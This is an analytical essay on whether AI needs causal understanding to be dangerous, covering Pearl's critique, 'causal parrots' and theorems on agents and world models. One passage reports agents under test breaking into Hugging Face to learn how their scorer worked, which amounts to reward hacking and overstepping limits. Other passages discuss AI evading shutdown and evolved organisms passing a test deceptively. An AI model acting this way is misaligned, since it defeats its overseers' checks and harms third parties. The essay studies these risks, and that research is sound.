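By January 2026, Pearl based his case on where language models get their knowledge. That month he told the podcaster Sam Harris that they summarise world models written by people, "rather than discovering those world models directly from the data" (StationLM's machine transcript, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, 2026). He said that they receive not the raw hospital data about a treatment but the interpretation of doctors who already have a model of the disease. He called language models a step towards general intelligence but said that they face mathematical limits "not crossable by scaling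 up".

This claim is narrower than the one from 2018. Pearl now grants that a language model can give correct answers about interventions and counterfactuals, but he denies that it could have worked them out for itself. He proposes a test to Peterman in which a system is given raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, and is allowed to run some experiments, to see whether it can do the work of a scientist. He thinks today's language models couldn't do this without the articles on the internet.

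The test is important because a model can't look up causes that nobody has written about. But it is stricter than anything we ask of human scientists, who spend years reading other people's conclusions before collecting their own data. A system that failed it could still know a great deal about the effects of actions in medicine, chemistry or computer security, as long as people had already discovered them.

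### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues developed the same idea into a formal hypothesis. They point out that the data may already contain the causal assumptions that the causal hierarchy theorem requires. If so, the theorem does not rule out that scaling up a model could give it the ability to infer causes, though it seems to. For example, a model can learn that temperature falls with altitude from thousands of measurements or from a Wikipedia article that states it.

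The main example comes from a published finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, only wealthy countries eat a lot of chocolate or win many prizes. Three fair coins decide whether a country is wealthy, whether it would eat a lot of chocolate if wealthy, and whether it would win many prizes if wealthy. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, because all of them are wealthy. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would win many prizes, the same share of all countries as before.

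If a text contains the causal diagram, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, a model trained on that text observes the diagram as it does any other data. Yet anyone who has read the diagram and knows that a quarter of countries win many prizes can answer the question about the intervention. Zečević and colleagues describe the process that produced such a text as a "meta" causal model. M₂ is meta to M₁ if observations of M₂, written L₁(M₂), can answer questions about interventions in M₁, written L₂(M₁).

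"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact appeared in its training data and repeating that fact minimised its training error. The paper calls such models "causal parrots". False claims in the training text would explain why their answers are sometimes wrong.

The conjecture is hard to test. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably infeasible to identify the meta model behind a real training set or to show that the causal facts were the answers with the lowest error. They tested only whether language models answer causal questions correctly. Early models did poorly on questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", and GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 correctly. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but by then the researchers had published some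 of their tests, and they suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on them.

One result fits poorly with the conjecture. In a small follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-4 six questions about chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it answered all six correctly, even though no text contains causal facts about Quabs. The model could have learned the general pattern of such arguments from text and applied it to new names, which would be consistent with a looser version of the conjecture. But a system that applies general patterns to new cases is doing more than repeating text, and under a loose enough version, any correct answer could be attributed to something in the training data.

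People also disagree about what "understanding" means. Zečević and colleagues suggest that it means learning from physical measurements, and that a model that only reads the results lacks it. But they also count a model as causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact about the intervention, wherever that fact came from. Causal understanding requires only having the right facts about interventions, so a language model can have it for some subjects and lack it for others. Knowing where the model's knowledge came from still helps predict where it will fail.

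### What the critics would add

In the Peterman interview, Pearl describes language models as very good at the first level of the ladder, where the task is to estimate probabilities from a limited sample. He would combine them with a calculus for interventions and counterfactuals, and with curiosity. His example of curiosity is a baby in a crib who shakes one toy after another until it knows which ones make a noise. Peterman asked whether a fleet of robots could supply some of what is missing by running experiments and feeding the results back into a language model. Pearl said "Sure", but he still wanted to understand how people do it.

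Pearl thinks interaction isn't enough without causal structure. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another, but he says it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried. This underestimates modern chess programs, which evaluate moves in positions they have never seen. His point about combinations is stronger. Separate trials of two drugs don't determine what happens to patients who take both, unless we also know something about how the drugs work. Xia and colleagues would supply such knowledge as a causal diagram. They train only networks consistent with the diagram, then check whether all the networks that fit the data agree about the effect.

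Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, also thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, objects to making models predict every detail, an argument that doesn't rest on the ladder of causation. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the next second of a video, and a model trained to do so wastes much of its capacity. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the present and the future into abstract descriptions and learns to predict the second from the first, so it can ignore details like the movement of leaves. To act, the system uses this model to simulate sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

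LeCun's group at Meta released a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. It learned first from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arm's movements. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop such world models.

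By Pearl's argument, the new objective would not be enough on its own, because a JEPA trained only on video still learns from passive observation. The robot recordings, by contrast, show what followed when the arm moved in a particular way. They are a good guide to the effects of actions as long as no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of movement and the result. So although LeCun emphasizes what a model predicts, his systems may learn the most about causes from the small amount of data about actions.

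Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT was already dangerous because dictators and greedy businesses could misuse it, though he denied in the same interview that it had a causal model. He fears that a more general AI's curiosity would extend to people. He told Peterman that a machine that wants control over its environment will treat us as part of that environment and may resort to blackmail to control us.

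## The view that AI can be dangerous without causal understanding

Some people think AI in general could be dangerous without a causal model, as Pearl said ChatGPT was. In their view, harm depends on what a system can bring about, which it can do by recalling what people have written, searching through options, or trying things until one works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension is similar, and its usual example is evolution.

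Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay by José Luis Ricón, describes a computer simulation of evolution in which a researcher wanted to keep the simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. The researcher regularly paused the simulation, tested the organisms, and removed the fast ones. The survivors behaved differently during the test and kept multiplying outside it. This looked like deception, but none of the organisms needed to know that there was a test, because those that happened to pass it left descendants.

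Ricón mainly aims to show that AI could be dangerous without exotic powers. He rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, and manipulation beyond the skill of the best human con artist, which leaves speed, memory and planning. In one of his scenarios, the system registers a company under a stolen identity and hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder. But he defines this AI as an agent whose world model is "vastly more accurate" than a human's in the areas that matter for competing over resources. A system that can predict how a new employee will react to a false story can already answer questions about interventions. So the essay supports only part of the view, and the rest depends on what each dangerous capability requires.

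### What foresight is worth

An invented calculation shows when a system can do without foresight. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each action the attacker tries has an even chance of working. If one mistake ends the attack, the chance of success is 0.5³², or about one in four billion. If the attacker can try up to ten times at each step, it is:

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)³² = 0.97

Now suppose that each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. The chance of getting through a single step is then about 83%, and the chance of getting through all 32 is about 0.3%, even though the attacker is as skilled as before.

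Causal understanding allows a system to reject a bad action without trying it, so it is most useful where trial and error is impractical. For each of the four capabilities, we can therefore ask what the system needs to know and whether it could get that knowledge without causal understanding.

| Capability | Typical question | Level of the ladder | Possible substitute for the system's own causal understanding |
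|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a human attacker | What comes next, and why did this step fail? | Intervention, and counterfactual for the diagnosis | Written instructions, and the attacker's own judgement |
| Cyber operations | What will this command do to this machine? | Intervention | Running the command and reading the result |
| Mass persuasion | What will this message do to this person's opinion? | Intervention | A tactic that other people have already tested |
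| Pursuit of an aim against people who adapt | How will they respond, and what gave the last attempt away? | Intervention and counterfactual | Many cheap failures, if the opponents allow them |

### Help to an attacker

A model can answer questions about a procedure that is already written down by association alone, as a causal parrot would. Finding out why a step failed is harder because it means working out what would have happened if the person had done something differently. Manuals cover the common failures, but diagnosing an unusual one may require understanding how the experiment works.

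Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

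The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models did seem to help with individual steps. At 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded, and 68.8% of that group managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

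Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but each attempt could take days, and they often couldn't tell why one had failed. The models frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues think that novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because skills like judging the health of cells by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration.

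That last obstacle would remain even for a model with a perfect causal understanding of cell biology, so the trial doesn't show that a lack of causal understanding was the problem. It also doesn't show what current models could do, or how much a trained attacker would gain. Someone who can recognise a wrong answer may get a lot of use out of a model that only recalls information.

### Cyber operations

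Trial and error works best in software, where a command succeeds or fails within seconds. An attacker who can run a command and see the result doesn't have to predict its effect. Ricón expects AI to find surprising attacks in code and games because their rules are strict and computers can simulate them efficiently. He doubts the same would hold for long chains of events in society.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to measure this ability. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview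 was still improving as it approached that limit. A system that relies heavily on search would improve with more tokens, but so would one that reasons carefully.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from 3 could be due to chance. The newer version also took over a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

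In all these tests the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would normally set off an alert had no consequences. Those are the conditions under which the attacker in the calculation succeeds 97% of the time. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against strong defences. Epoch AI reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence that test results overstate the danger, though safeguards or a lack of willing attackers could also explain why no catastrophe followed. A system that can break only into poorly defended networks could still do serious harm, since some hospitals and small utilities lack good security.

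### Persuasion

How a message changes someone's opinion is a question about an intervention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research, but the AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

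In a further experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of this advantage seems to come from how much the AI says. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it stated about 12 checkable facts per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A system that can quickly produce plausible claims, true or false, may not need much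 of a model of the person it is talking to.

The tactics also came from people. The researchers told the AI to rely on information because earlier experiments had found that this works, and in the donation experiment they told it to explain what a gift achieves. So at least the general causal knowledge was already in the prompt. Persuasion is therefore the best example so far of how a system could be dangerous by using other people's understanding of causes. The example is imperfect because the AI still had to choose claims that suited the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't explain why making more claims is more persuasive.

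It's also unclear whether these effects amount to mass persuasion. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were volunteers in an online survey who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and few people would give a political campaign that much attention.

### Opponents who adapt

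Each capability so far has relied on written knowledge, retries without penalty or a tested tactic in place of foresight. Once people notice a hostile system, they can deprive it of all three.

Suppose people are trying to shut down an AI system that has learned from old records that nobody checks a certain account at weekends. Nobody checked because nobody had a reason to. Once the defenders are suspicious, using the account may itself cause them to check it, and they may even leave it open as a trap. The old records cover only ordinary use of the account, so they don't show how likely the system is to be caught now. Estimating that requires knowing why nobody checked. If the system loses access, it also has to work out whether the defenders would have noticed if it had acted differently, which is a counterfactual question.

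The fourth capability therefore seems the most likely to require causal understanding, and some theorists claim to have proved that sufficiently robust control implies a causal model. The simulated organisms are a reason for caution, though, because they got past a researcher who was actively trying to control them through blind selection alone, the same way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. But selection requires many failures, and human opponents can learn from those failures too. The researcher eventually found a way to control the organisms. An AI system that ran as thousands of copies could keep operating after losing many of them, provided that the losses didn't reveal what the rest were doing.

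In 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a rare example of how agents behave when something stands between them and a goal. Investigators working with METR, a research nonprofit, published their findings in August. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

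Some agents even joined experiments that put their own results at risk to produce information for the others. They put effort into finding out how something worked, which suggests that causal knowledge was useful to them and that capable systems don't simply repeat whatever has worked before. The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records and couldn't be sure that it hadn't misled them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). It is also limited because the scorer was a program, and outwitting a program is different from outlasting people who change their plans.

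### Whether these successes already involve causal knowledge

People who think dangerous AI requires causal understanding have a good objection. A system that completes 22 steps of a network attack must know a great deal about what commands do, and that is already causal understanding. The calculation about the 32-step attack depends on the same knowledge. It gave every action an even chance of working, but nearly all possible commands achieve nothing, so an attacker with those odds already understands a lot about computers. If the chance per try were one in a million, ten tries per step would be useless. On this reading, the network attacks show that a system with many small pieces of causal knowledge can be dangerous, but they don't show whether a system without any could be.

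If every useful fact about an action counts as causal understanding, then dangerous AI does require it, but only because almost any competence involves such facts. Current systems would already meet that requirement, so it would offer no reassurance. The claim is more informative if it means that a dangerous system needs a general causal model, from which it can work out the effects of actions that it hasn't tried or read about. The network attacks and the persuasion experiments give no sign that the kinds of harm they involve require such a model. It remains unclear whether a system would need one to outlast people who adapt, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

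Success rates alone don't show whether a system has a general model or a large stock of local knowledge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model solving school mathematics problems. After seeing three problems of one kind, the model may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may solve the next one by habit.

A better test would use a simulated network with invented rules, so that no existing text could describe it. The system would have to predict the result of each new action before taking it. With 20 actions and two equally likely results for each, a guesser would get about 10 right, and 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tests. A high score would therefore be hard to explain by luck or recall.

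The testers would then change one rule and tell the system about the change. A system with a general causal model should correct its predictions for every action that depends on that rule and leave the others alone. A system with only local knowledge would have to relearn the affected actions one at a time, and the testers could tell the two apart by counting the extra mistakes. AISI said in May 2026 that it was developing simulated networks with active defences, where those mistakes would also have consequences. Nwadike and colleagues would examine the steps a model writes down on the way to its answer, but those steps may not reflect how it reached the answer, so scoring the predictions is safer.

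## Theorems on whether a capable agent must have learned a causal model

Tests on real systems can't yet show whether an AI needs a general causal model to outlast people who adapt, but a simpler version of the question has a mathematical answer. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned what causes what if it makes nearly the best possible decisions however its environment changes. The theorem's relevance to real AI depends on which changes the agent has to cope with and how good its decisions have to be.

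The idea is much older than the proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem". Richens and Everitt point out that it proves something much weaker than what people often take it to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Even a trivial regulator can satisfy the theorem. One that responded in the same way to every state of the system, like a heater that is always off, would count as a model.

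The newer theorems start from how well an agent performs. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision, and regret is the gap between the average score of the best possible policy and the agent's own. If the best possible policy wins £1 on 80% of bets and nothing on the rest, and the agent wins £1 on only 70%, the agent's regret is 10 pence per bet, or 0.1.

### The setting and its assumptions

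In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, and its score depends on the environment and the decision. For example, the agent might forecast storms from a barometer. The environment has a true causal diagram that includes every common cause, but the agent doesn't have to know the diagram or observe all its variables. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what they did, and the agent has to decide without practice in the new conditions.

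In the earlier barometer example, a low needle on an ordinary day means a 59% chance of a storm, so the agent should forecast one. If the agent learns that someone has set the needle by hand, the chance is 18% wherever the needle points, so it should forecast no storm. An agent that changes its forecast this way is behaving as if the needle doesn't cause storms.

The theorem covers "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable. Examples are fixing a variable at 1, adding 5 to it, or turning every yes into a no. A rule such as "make Y match X" doesn't qualify, because it would create a loop if Y were a cause of X, and the proof can't assume that Y isn't. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random and the agent knows only the probabilities.

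Telling the agent what has changed makes its task easier, which makes the result stronger. An agent that can do the task without this information could also do it with it, by ignoring it. So the harder task also requires any knowledge that the easier one requires.

The proof makes two main assumptions about the task:

- The agent's decision affects its score directly, but doesn't change anything else in the environment that affects the score. Forecasting and classification usually meet this condition, while steering a robot doesn't.
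- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one decision were best in every possible environment, an agent could make it without knowing anything.

### How a bet reveals a cause

A simplified example shows how the proof works. X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent bets on the value of Y, winning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1. We want to find p from the agent's bets, without looking at Y.

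We offer the agent a mixture of two interventions. With probability q we apply do(X=1) and let Y take whatever value follows, and otherwise we apply do(Y=0). Y is then 1 with probability q × p. When q is small, the agent should bet on 0. As we raise q, it should switch to 1 when q × p passes one half, which happens at:

q = 1/(2p)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If p is below one half, the agent never switches under do(Y=0), so we use do(Y=1) instead, and the agent switches at q = 1/(2(1 − p)).

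Repeating the procedure with do(X=0) gives the chance that Y is 1 in that case. If the two chances differ, X affects Y. An observer can therefore use a good bettor's choices to tell apart the two earlier worlds, which produced identical records in which X and Y agreed 90% of the time. In world A, where Y copies X, the agent's bet switches at q = 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56. In world B, where X copies Y, setting X to 1 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so betting on 0 is better for every q below 1.

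The full proof works backwards from the score. It first derives the probabilities for the variables that affect the score directly, then for the causes of those variables, and so on up the diagram. This way, it can recover a causal link between two variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt find this surprising, since all the evidence comes from one agent's choices about one score.

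### What the three theorems say

Theorem 1 is about perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal diagram and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the score. "Almost all" again leaves out a set of measure zero. An exception would be a task where one variable changes the spread of another but not its average, and only the average matters for the decision.

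Theorem 2 allows the agent some regret. In the betting example, a bet on 1 wins with probability qp and a bet on 0 with probability 1 − qp, so the worse bet has a regret of |2qp − 1|. An agent allowed a regret of 0.1 can make either bet when that regret is at most 0.1. When p is 0.8, it can switch bets anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so our estimate of p could be anything from about 0.73 to 0.89.

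| Regret allowed | Values of q at which the bet may switch | Estimate of p, if the truth is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.619 to 0.631 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.563 to 0.688 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 to 0.938 | 0.53 to 1 |

Cutting the regret from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the error about ten times smaller. More generally, Theorem 2 proves that for small regret, the worst-case error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to the regret. The procedure can miss weak causes, though it never adds false links to the diagram. Suppose setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that Y is 1 from 0.80 to 0.85. With a regret of 0.1, the possible ranges for the two chances overlap, so the procedure leaves out the link between X and Y.

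Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can compute good policies under these interventions. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. This holds for any score that depends on the variables in the model, including scores the original agent never pursued. A system that could forecast blackouts accurately under every change to a power grid would therefore have the information needed to work out which changes cause one.

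These theorems don't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what observations alone can reveal. The agent's decisions under interventions depend on the effects of those interventions, so they contain information that observations lack. Richens and Everitt show that good decisions about a single score almost always contain enough information to work out the rest of the causal model.

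### "No competence without understanding"

Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model of the system. They are responding to AI systems that seem to offer competence without understanding, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins accurately but, according to a study they cite, hasn't improved our understanding of how proteins fold.

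This conflicts with Dennett's competence without comprehension only when the competence is robust. His idea still holds for competence within a limited range of conditions, which covers much of what people, animals and machines do. AlphaFold, for example, can be very useful without having low regret under every intervention on the chemistry of a cell. Similarly, the simulated organisms that evaded the researcher's test did well at that one test, and nothing suggests that they would have done well at any other test he might have chosen.

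The word "control" also overstates what the 2024 proof covers, because the proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment. That excludes most of what engineers call control, including the control of fusion plasmas, which Richens and Everitt mention. They expected the result to extend to such tasks because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

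Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor moving to a new ward better illustrates what the theorem covers. All the patients on the ward have received a certain treatment, and the doctor has to judge each patient's risk without first making random decisions to see what happens. To do this well, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms. Real doctors do this tolerably well with incomplete and partly mistaken knowledge, which fits Theorem 2 better than Theorem 1.

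### Changing the goal in place of the environment

Unlike the bettor, most AI agents take many actions and are judged by whether they reach a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for such agents. Here the environment stays the same, and the agent has to be good at many different goals.

The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − d times the best possible probability, where d is the allowed shortfall.

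To see how the proof works, imagine a robot that can pull a lever, which opens a gate with an unknown probability P. The gate closes again before each pull. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open at most k times
- raise its right arm, then pull the lever ten times and have the gate open more than k times

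The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so the best it can do is raise the arm that goes with the more likely result. If P is 0.8, the chance of more than seven openings is 68% and the chance of more than eight is 38%. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 7 and its left arm for k of 8 or more, and the switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8 for P. We need only the first movement, so we don't have to wait for the pulls.

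Ten pulls give only a rough answer, since the switch would come at 8 for any P between about 0.74 and 0.84. Longer goals narrow the range. Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the lever and pulling it and one for the result, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For P = 0.8, the formula gives the following limits on the error.

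| Allowed shortfall d | Depth n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The bottom row is the most surprising. An agent with a shortfall of 0.9 may reach its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet at depth 1,001 its choices still reveal P to within 0.06. With hundreds of pulls, one of the two results is nearly certain unless k is very close to the expected number of openings. An agent that picked the unlikely result would almost never succeed, so even a poor agent has to pick the likely one.

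The formula allows much larger relative errors for rare events. If the gate opens once in a thousand pulls, then at depth 101 and a shortfall of 0.1 the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the bound while treating a rare event as impossible.

Some agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals depend only on the outcome of its next action, it can be perfect at them without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

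They also tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random actions could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This is encouraging for applying the theorem to imperfect agents, although a fully visible environment with 20 states is much simpler than a computer network or an economy.

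### Why a transition model is less than a causal model

The lever's probability is a fact about an intervention, because it describes what happens when the robot acts. An agent whose policy encodes all such probabilities has some causal understanding of its own actions, but it may lack a causal model of how the parts of its environment affect one another.

Suppose an agent's only actions are to take an umbrella or leave it at home. To plan, it needs only its transition probabilities, which describe how the pressure, the barometer needle and the storm are likely to change from one hour to the next. It can't work out from them whether the needle moves the pressure or the pressure moves the needle within the same hour, so it can't predict what will happen when someone else pushes the needle. If pushing the needle were one of its own actions, its transition probabilities would include the effect.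 Richens and colleagues make the same point with two generic variables. They conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

This difference matters for an AI system that people are trying to shut down, because the 2025 theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The theorem could cover a defender who always reacts to the same situation in the same way, because those reactions would be part of the fixed probabilities. We can conclude little from it about people who learn, because the agent can't observe what they have learned.

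The 2024 theorem comes closer to this case, because revoking an account or planting false information is an intervention on the system's environment. It therefore supports the claim that a system needs a causal model to keep acting well against opponents who can change anything. It supports that claim much less for a system that only has to keep its access for a week, or whose opponents will probably make one of three standard moves.

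### Agents that randomise, can't see everything or are good only in places

The 2025 proof relies on the robot committing to one arm. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would succeed half the time whatever the lever does, because the chances of the two results add up to 1. Its shortfall would be at most one half, even if it knew nothing about P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that if the shortfall is below one half, the policy of an agent that randomises still reveals P, though less precisely, because the agent has to favour the likelier result whenever the odds are lopsided enough. For P = 0.8, a shortfall of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the limit on the error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10.

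Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so an agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem assumed. The lever's ten pulls can produce many sequences of openings, and the original goals combine large numbers of them. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, such as "the gate opens seven times in a row" or "the gate stays shut on the first pull". With P = 0.8, seven openings in a row have a 21% chance and a single failure has a 20% chance, so a perfect agent chooses the seven openings. It would choose the single failure over eight openings, which have a 17% chance. Those two choices place P between about 0.80 and 0.81.

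His third result extends the theorem to agents that can't see the true state of their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. This is weaker than it sounds because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it needs to, and may meet a goal without noticing, so it needs knowledge only for the first movement. Cifuentes points out that even a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if the goals concerned what it observes, and that adding a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Real agents usually have goals about what they observe and are penalized for slowness.

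Another weakness of the 2025 theorem is that it assumes the agent is competent at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent always takes the same action in the same situation and considers only the current state and its goal, then no fixed limit below 100% on its shortfall from the best possible agent holds at every goal depth. Small shortfalls can compound over long goals. An agent that achieves one sub-goal 99% as often as the best possible agent will achieve ten in a row about 90% as often, and 500 in a row less than 1% as often. The 2025 theorem still holds for any particular depth, and the new result doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done, as most AI agents do.

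Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. In their example, an agent shopping on a website may succeed if it gets a few critical steps right, such as logging in, even if it is wrong about the rest of the site. If an agent has a small shortfall on goals that depend only on one transition, that transition's probability can be estimated from its policy, whatever it does elsewhere. Their limit on the error shrinks faster with n than the earlier one, but for P = 0.8 and a shortfall of 0.1 it levels off at 0.02.

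Their procedure is also limited in practice because it takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. Testers who already know how often a login works could use it to find out whether an agent knows this too, but they couldn't use it to learn something only the agent knows.

### From the theorems to real AI systems

No existing system is known to meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, and it is hard to see how anyone could check. A variable with two values has four possible local interventions: leaving it alone, flipping it, setting it to 0 or setting it to 1. Ten such variables allow just over a million combinations (4¹⁰), before counting mixtures of them in different proportions, and a hospital or a power grid has far more than ten variables.

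The theorems are more useful as a rough scale than as a pass-fail test. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, and the experiment with 20 states also suggests this. If so, the more kinds of change an AI system can handle, the more causal knowledge it probably has. This conjecture seems right to me for ordinary cases, but the theorems don't prove it.

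A system can also be dangerous while falling well short of the performance the theorems require. In the betting example, an agent with a regret of 0.5 revealed only that p was between 0.53 and 1. Someone who wants to break into hospitals doesn't need an agent that performs almost perfectly at every hospital, because one success in ten attempts may be enough. The 2025 theorem allows a high failure rate, but only if the agent stays within that rate on very long goals of every kind.

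Trial and error is another way around the conclusion. Richens and Everitt focus on agents that adapt to a change without retraining. An agent that can experiment after each change could learn what works in the new conditions and reach low regret without having known the relevant causes beforehand. As in the 32-step attack, this works only while failed attempts do little to set the agent back, so the theorem matters most when the agent needs to predict what will work before acting.

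Even when an agent meets all the conditions, the theorems show only that an outsider could recover a model from its policy. In the betting example, we found p by choosing the interventions, recording the bets and doing the algebra. We could have found p just as well from a printed table that listed the right bet for every q in steps of 0.001, although the number 0.8 might appear nowhere in it as a probability. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

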